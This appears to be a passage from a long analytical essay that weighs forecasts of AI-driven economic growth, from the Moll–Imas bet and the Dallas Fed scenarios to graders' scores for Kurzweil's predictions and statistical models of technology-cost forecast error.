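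In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a further reissue, Quiggin (2026) applies the argument to tokens, the small units of text in which companies sell AI output. If demand for tokens grows too slowly, most of the money invested in data centres will be lost. In late November he thought it "a bit more plausible" that AI would transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely unaffected, but added that nobody could be sure.

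### The bet on 15% growth

Quiggin returned to his review after seeing a discussion of an essay by two other economists. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. They are very optimistic about AI itself. They also accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion once machines replace labour, but argue that five things would all have to go right:

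- AI automates tasks quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI can produce, instead of on personal services or scarce materials.
- Customers can afford the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks with AI don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

The second point combines the bottleneck argument with Quiggin's. The essay doesn't assign probabilities to the five points, and they aren't independent, since fast progress in research would also speed up automation. This makes it hard to tell from the list how unlikely the explosion is.

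Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years is forecasting average growth of 4.7% a year. If growth started at 2% and rose steadily, it would have to reach about 7% by year 15. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

Moll has also bet on his view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho lose $240,000 if inflation-adjusted US GDP per person rises by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill lose $60,000 if it doesn't. The bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a slump doesn't count.

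At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. They may well need a higher chance for the bet to be worthwhile, because they would collect their winnings in a much richer world. The bet can't settle what happens in 2045, and Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100.

### Forecasts from 2% to 100%

A chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas covers the widest range of outcomes. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr plot American GDP per person since 1870 and extend it to 2050 under four scenarios. According to Moneywise, growth continues at 1.9% a year in the first scenario, and AI raises it to 2.1% in the second, which would make the average American about $2,900 a year richer by 2050. In the third, GDP per person rises steeply after a benign singularity, and in the fourth it falls to zero because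 humanity goes extinct.

The bank's central forecast is the second line, which Wynne and Derr describe as "not trivial but not earth shattering either" (quoted by Thornhill in *Who's right about AI*). Richey complains in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that the singularity lines don't come from any model. He is right, and a reader can't use them to estimate when or how fast either outcome might arrive. But the singularity lines show that the steady line depends on there being no singularity.

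*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute and partners, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030, but GDP to grow by only 2.5% a year. So most economists' low forecasts don't come from doubting that AI will improve.

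The table shows what various growth rates would mean if each lasted 15 years. Moll and Imas collected the last three, from people who work or have worked at AI companies:

| Forecast | Growth per year | Multiple after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Official long-run baseline, US GDP | 1.7% | 1.3 |
| Wynne and Derr, with AI | 2.1% | 1.4 |
| Survey median | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | 1.8–2.1 |
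| Dario Amodei | 10–15% | 4–8 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | 51 or more |
| Sholto Douglas | 100% | 33,000 |

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups disagree less about AI than about their starting beliefs, and reports that even paying people to find common ground hasn't led them to agree. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady growth needs far more evidence to forecast 30% growth than someone who starts from the speed of progress in an AI company.

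In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between the camps. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think human and organisational change will determine how fast its effects arrive, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If so, institutions are the weak link, which is a good reason to expect delays at hospitals and courts but a weaker reason to expect them at new companies that can organise themselves around AI from the start.

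### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

US output per hour rose by 2.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (GSFM, 2026), a note from a fund manager. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that AI is starting to raise productivity (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He argues that productivity follows a J-shaped curve because companies spend time and money reorganising around a new technology before they see the gains.

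Other explanations are at least as good. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* calculates that labour grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–19, while output grew about as fast as before. Companies may have been shedding staff they had kept on after the pandemic. GSFM adds that building data centres raises GDP but employs few people, so output per hour rises whether or not AI helps anyone work faster. In late November, the economist Justin Wolfers wrote in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (2026) that the AI productivity boom had yet to arrive.

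Even if AI caused the whole improvement, it might not last. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this possibility to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. After that, output stayed higher but growth returned to its old rate. AI would have a more lasting effect if it kept leading to further inventions, as the electric dynamo did, or improved research itself, as the microscope did. A year or two of data is too little to distinguish these cases.

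Investors are already betting on larger productivity gains from AI. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend about twice that in 2026. The paper calculates that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. That would be an enormous gain for one sector, but the bottleneck argument implies that it may not reach the others.

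At the start of the century, Kurzweil wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* compares this forecast with growth from 2002 to 2024, which averaged about 2%. So income stayed close to its old trend while computing became thousands of times cheaper.

### GDP when goods are almost free

GDP may understate what AI does for people, because it values goods at their prices. Suppose a million patients a year each pay $200 for a diagnosis, which adds $200 million to GDP. AI then cuts the price to one cent, and ten million people a year get one. The extra nine million diagnoses would be worth $1.8 billion at the old price but are worth only $90,000 at the new one. A further tenfold increase in the number of diagnoses would add just $900,000.

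Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The new price reflects what one more diagnosis is worth to someone who can already have as many as they like. It leaves out what the first one was worth to a patient who couldn't afford it before. Statisticians regularly update the prices they use, so once a good is nearly free, it soon has almost no weight in measured growth, however much of it people use. The Stanford lab plans to supplement its tracker with GDP-B, which tries to include the value people get from free goods.

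AI also causes more ordinary accounting problems. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) points out that national accounts have no separate entry for AI. When a company rents AI through the cloud, statisticians usually record the rental as a running cost instead of an investment. Official price indexes also miss much of the fall in the price of a given AI capability.

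These problems could hide a large improvement in people's lives, but hardly an explosion in the production of ordinary goods. Nordhaus argues that if unmeasured improvements in computing were making other industries much more productive, the gains would appear in those industries' output. If robots doubled the number of houses and cars every year, GDP would rise very fast. A forecaster who expects AI to provide abundant advice, entertainment and software could therefore be right about 2045 even if measured income stayed near its 2% trend. GDP is still a fair test of a forecast of material abundance, until material goods become almost free too.

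### Average income and wages

GDP per person is an average, so it can rise while wages fall. Suppose income per person is 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 goes to the owners of capital. If AI takes over so many tasks that income per person doubles to 200 but labour's share falls to 20%, wages drop to 40, and someone who lives on wages alone is a third poorer.

Nordhaus's simulation has a much better result for workers, with wages growing by 200% a year by year 80 even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. In his model, better machines always make workers more valuable. With his elasticity of 1.25 and a constant number of workers, labour's share falls from 60% to 20% only after output has risen 243-fold, by which point wages have risen 81-fold.

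The two results differ because in Nordhaus's model machines get better at their own work without taking over workers' tasks. Once a machine can do everything a worker does, employers have no reason to pay the worker more than the machine costs, and Kurzweil expects that cost to keep falling. The same exponential trend that makes people rich on average could then push wages towards zero, so how most people fared would depend on who owned the machines or how governments distributed the income from them.

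## How dated predictions have been graded

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2060, but many people have graded the forecasts Kurzweil made for 2009 and 2019. Their estimates of how often he was right range from 7% to 94%. Other researchers have tested trend extrapolation itself on the costs of dozens of technologies, and their results are much easier to interpret.

### Scores from 7% to 94%

Most of the graded predictions come from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil first graded his predictions for 2009 in January 2010, according to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), an IEEE Spectrum article by the science journalist John Rennie. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and called 89 entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years.

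By October, Kurzweil had divided the same book into 147 predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he rates 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and three as wrong.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong asked volunteers to rate 172 predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people answered his appeal, and others joined through a volunteering website. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions for 2019. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) summarises both rounds.

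The lowest score for Kurzweil's predictions comes from a software engineer who reviewed several well-known futurists in 2022. He found four of 59 gradable predictions correct, using a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited as proof of an 86% success rate.

| Grader | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 1–3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
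| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Volunteers from the website | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | about two-thirds |
| Software engineer, 2022 | 59 for 2019 or earlier | 7% | 93% |

("Right" includes Kurzweil's "essentially correct" and the volunteers' "weakly true". The remaining predictions were partly right or impossible to decide.)

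### Why the graders disagree

Scores differ partly because graders divide the text differently. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which counts as one correct prediction out of two. A grader who treated the sentence as a single prediction would count zero out of one. The 2022 reviewer required every part of a prediction to be right, which partly explains the low score in that review.

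Vague wording has a larger effect on the grades. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. He marks this correct, citing music players worn on the sleeve, a running shoe with a microprocessor in the sole and a line of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He rates this essentially correct, counting the printer on the desk and noting that each processor core could count as a separate computer.

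In other cases he treats the existence of a technology as evidence that people commonly use it. He had forecast that people would commonly use translating telephones by 2009. The first such apps reached smartphones that year, most of them in the last few months, and he argues that "commonly used" doesn't mean ubiquitous. He also stands by his claim that three-dimensional chips were common, but his essay cites a forecast that chips with the main new kind of vertical connection would make up only 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

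Other predictions came true late. Kurzweil expected the top supercomputer of 2009 to perform 20 quadrillion operations per second. When he graded the prediction in 2010, he counted it as essentially correct because IBM was building such a machine and planned to start it up in 2012.

Rennie mainly criticizes Kurzweil's predictions for having so many loopholes that they are almost impossible to prove wrong. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and the environment, with images written directly onto the retina. Taken literally, this was false, but if it meant only that small devices would take over many of the computer's jobs, it was already coming true when he spoke, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

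Kurzweil replies that his critics pick out a handful of failures and ignore more than a hundred successes. He adds that the book gave its forecasts by decade, and that sceptics had expected many of these things to take centuries or never happen. The complaint about selection is fair, but Armstrong's volunteers graded the whole list and still found less than half of it true. Their scores are probably the best guide to how the predictions for 2009 turned out, because the volunteers had no stake in the result and could give partial credit.

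None of these scores accounts for how hard a prediction was to make. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the call for volunteers, told graders to ignore difficulty, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. The prediction they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Rennie makes a similar point about Kurzweil's most praised forecast, the rise of the internet. In 1987, three years before Kurzweil's book containing the forecast came out, the French were already using almost three million home terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. The 2022 reviewer gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but Caplan mostly bets against other people's bold predictions.

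### Late by ten years, or twice as slow

Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were less accurate than his ten-year ones. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, many of his failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020, so he was often right about what would happen but expected it too soon.

Two ways of correcting for this give very different dates. If everything happens ten years later than he says, the Singularity moves from 2045 to 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he says, counting from his 2005 book, it moves to 2085.

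His forecasts of computing power fit the second pattern better. The supercomputer was three years late on a forecast made about ten years ahead. In 1999 he predicted that by 2019 a $4,000 machine would perform $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, his estimate for the human brain. At the end of 2025, the same sum, adjusted for inflation, bought about a fourteenth of that computing power in the leading AI chip. Even at Kurzweil's current estimate of 16 months per doubling, chips won't reach the target until early 2031, about 12 years late on a forecast made 20 years ahead. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't suggest a fixed delay.

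### Quantities and products

Kurzweil claims that the law of accelerating returns predicts quantities, such as computing power per dollar, much better than it predicts which products will succeed. None of the graders scored these two kinds of prediction separately. His self-assessment mostly covers predictions about products and habits, so even if its score of 86% were accurate, it would be weak evidence for the law.

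His computing forecasts seem to have done better than his product forecasts. The computing forecasts were too high, but computing kept getting cheaper, so one can estimate how late each will be. Some of the product forecasts were far from coming true. Armstrong's 34 volunteers were unanimous on only five predictions for 2019. They marked all five false, and all five were about virtual reality or lifelike projections of people, including a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch. Cheaper chips make such a product more feasible, but someone still has to invent the rest of it and people have to want it.

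Other forecasters also have trouble predicting products. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT Technology Review's picks of breakthrough technologies were poor forecasts. It suggests tracking which components are improving rapidly, which is close to Kurzweil's method when he predicts only quantities.

Kurzweil's better record is limited to quantities that had already been growing exponentially for decades. His forecast for another quantity, life expectancy, was too high. He predicted it would exceed 100 by 2019, but even Japanese women had reached only 87 by 2025.

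### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029. His criterion is the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet on the prediction with the software pioneer Mitch Kapor. The bet's rules have three judges each question the computer for two hours and each of three people for two hours. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. Kurzweil says that if a machine first passes in 2033, he will lose the bet but his vision will still have been "essentially correct".

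In late 2026 he looks likely to win. Public models can complete some software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, so they should be able to handle a two-hour conversation. The main difficulty may be that a machine has to hide what it does better than people, and companies have little reason to train their products to do that.

A stricter criterion is whether AI can do whatever a skilled person can do at work. AI hasn't met it yet, since OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the company's research tasks that take two to four hours. But Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's researchers in 2027. IEEE Spectrum reported that in 2010 many researchers considered the predicted date highly unrealistic. It now looks reasonable, and some forecasters would call it late.

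This is Kurzweil's most impressive forecast, but it gives his method only limited support. Developers got this far without the brain research he was counting on, and with hardware years behind his 2001 curve. So he may get the date right even though the price curve he used to justify it was wrong.

### Hindcasts of 62 technologies

Kurzweil is one forecaster, and he chose which trends to write about. A better test applies the same rule to many technologies. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They tested six formulas by running hindcasts from many past dates. One was the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage per year. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for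 aircraft in 1936, and in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind.

Exponential improvement also turned out to be common outside computing. Beer and offshore gas pipelines improved exponentially, but much more slowly than computers. These results suggest that computing follows the same kind of curve as other technologies but improves faster. Kurzweil, by contrast, restricts his law to information technologies and excludes products such as the razor.

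Nagy and colleagues used solar prices up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a typical error of about a factor of five.

### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

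$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

Each year the cost changes by its usual percentage, given by $\mu$, plus a random shock $n_t$ of typical size $K$. The shocks last, so if a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%. A forecaster who fits a fixed line would instead expect the price to return to that line.

If she estimates $\mu$ from the last $m$ yearly changes and forecasts $\tau$ years ahead, the variance of her error is

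$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term comes from new shocks, which partly cancel out. The second comes from the forecaster's error in estimating the slope, which takes the forecast further from the truth every year. With 37 years of data, shocks cause most of the error for the first 37 years of the forecast, and after that the slope error does.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast period about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because good years tend to follow good years, so shocks cancel out less than independent shocks would. Allowing for this nearly doubles the predicted variance.

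Transistors make a good example, because their cost halved about every 16.6 months over the 38 years in the data, close to the rate Kurzweil now gives for computing. Their $\mu$ is −0.50 and their $K$ is 0.24. For a forecast 19 years ahead, such as one from 2026 to 2045, the central estimate is a fall of $e^{0.5 \times 19}$, or about 13,000-fold. The corrected formula gives a standard deviation of 1.75 in the logarithm. Two standard deviations either way, which should cover about 95% of outcomes, is a factor of $e^{3.5}$, or 33:

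| Years ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 19 | 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected fall in cost | 1.6-fold | 12-fold | 150-fold | 13,000-fold | $7 \times 10^{15}$-fold |
| Margin either way, as a factor | 1.6 | 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 16,000 |
| The same margin, in years of progress | 1 | 3 | 4.6 | 7 | 19 |

By 2045 the cost could therefore have fallen anywhere from about 400-fold to 440,000-fold without anything unusual happening. This wide range is equivalent to reaching a given cost up to seven years early or late, so the forecast is still useful for planning. The last column is for a forecast from 2026 to 2099. In the data set, only the price of American milk has a long enough record to test a forecast 73 years ahead.

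The real uncertainty is probably larger. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Someone in 1970 who expected nuclear power to get steadily cheaper would have been badly wrong, but the results leave out that kind of error. Even among the technologies they kept, progress beyond about 11 years tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

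### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

Some critics suspect that people predict the Singularity will happen when they would like it to. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She plotted their predicted dates against the year each of them would turn 70, and the two matched. Kevin Kelly later turned this into the Maes–Garreau law, named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within their maker's lifetime.

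Maes had a small sample of people who worked in the same place. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law on 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Many forecasters gave dates well before the end of their expected lives, and many gave dates well after it, so the study didn't confirm the law.

That result counts most against the strict version, in which people expect AI just before they die. The looser suspicion that hope makes people choose earlier dates is harder to test, because a 25-year-old who expects AI within 40 years will probably live to see it whether or not hope influenced her forecast. A better test would be to check whether older people give earlier dates than younger people with the same evidence.

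Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he will be 97 in 2045, well past the age in Maes's plot. His successive dates for longevity escape velocity look more suspicious because he would have a fair chance of living to see each of them, but a motive is not evidence that a forecast is wrong. Anyone can check why his forecasts have failed or succeeded.

### What a track record can't test

Even a perfect record would not show whether the trends continue through a singularity. Suppose someone thinks computing is equally likely to keep its growth rate through the Singularity or to change rate when machines take over research. Both possibilities give the same forecasts for every year before the takeover. If 100 of those forecasts come true, she should be more confident that the trend will hold until the takeover, but she still has no reason to favour either possibility for the years after it. The 1960 population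 formula also gave good forecasts for three decades, but they were no guide to what happened once families became smaller.

Farmer and Lafond note that several of their 53 technologies changed course abruptly, but conclude that such breaks aren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Because the past data include these breaks, the forecasts' margins of error allow for price shocks and new production methods, but they can't allow for machines replacing the researchers, which didn't happen to any of the technologies during the period studied.

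Moore's law and Wright's law forecast costs about equally well. In almost every case that Nagy and colleagues examined, total production had grown roughly exponentially. When it does, a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of production also falls by a steady percentage each year, so the two laws give nearly the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) repeated the comparison using random walks and found Wright's law only slightly better. The two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

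Suppose the total number of units made has been doubling every two years and the cost has been halving every four. Machines then take over the factories, and the total starts doubling every month. Under Moore's law, the cost still halves over the next four years, while under Wright's law it halves every two months and falls by a factor of nearly 17 million over the same period. Material or energy prices would probably stop the fall long before that, but a forecaster would still have to choose between the two laws, with almost no help from decades of hindcasts.
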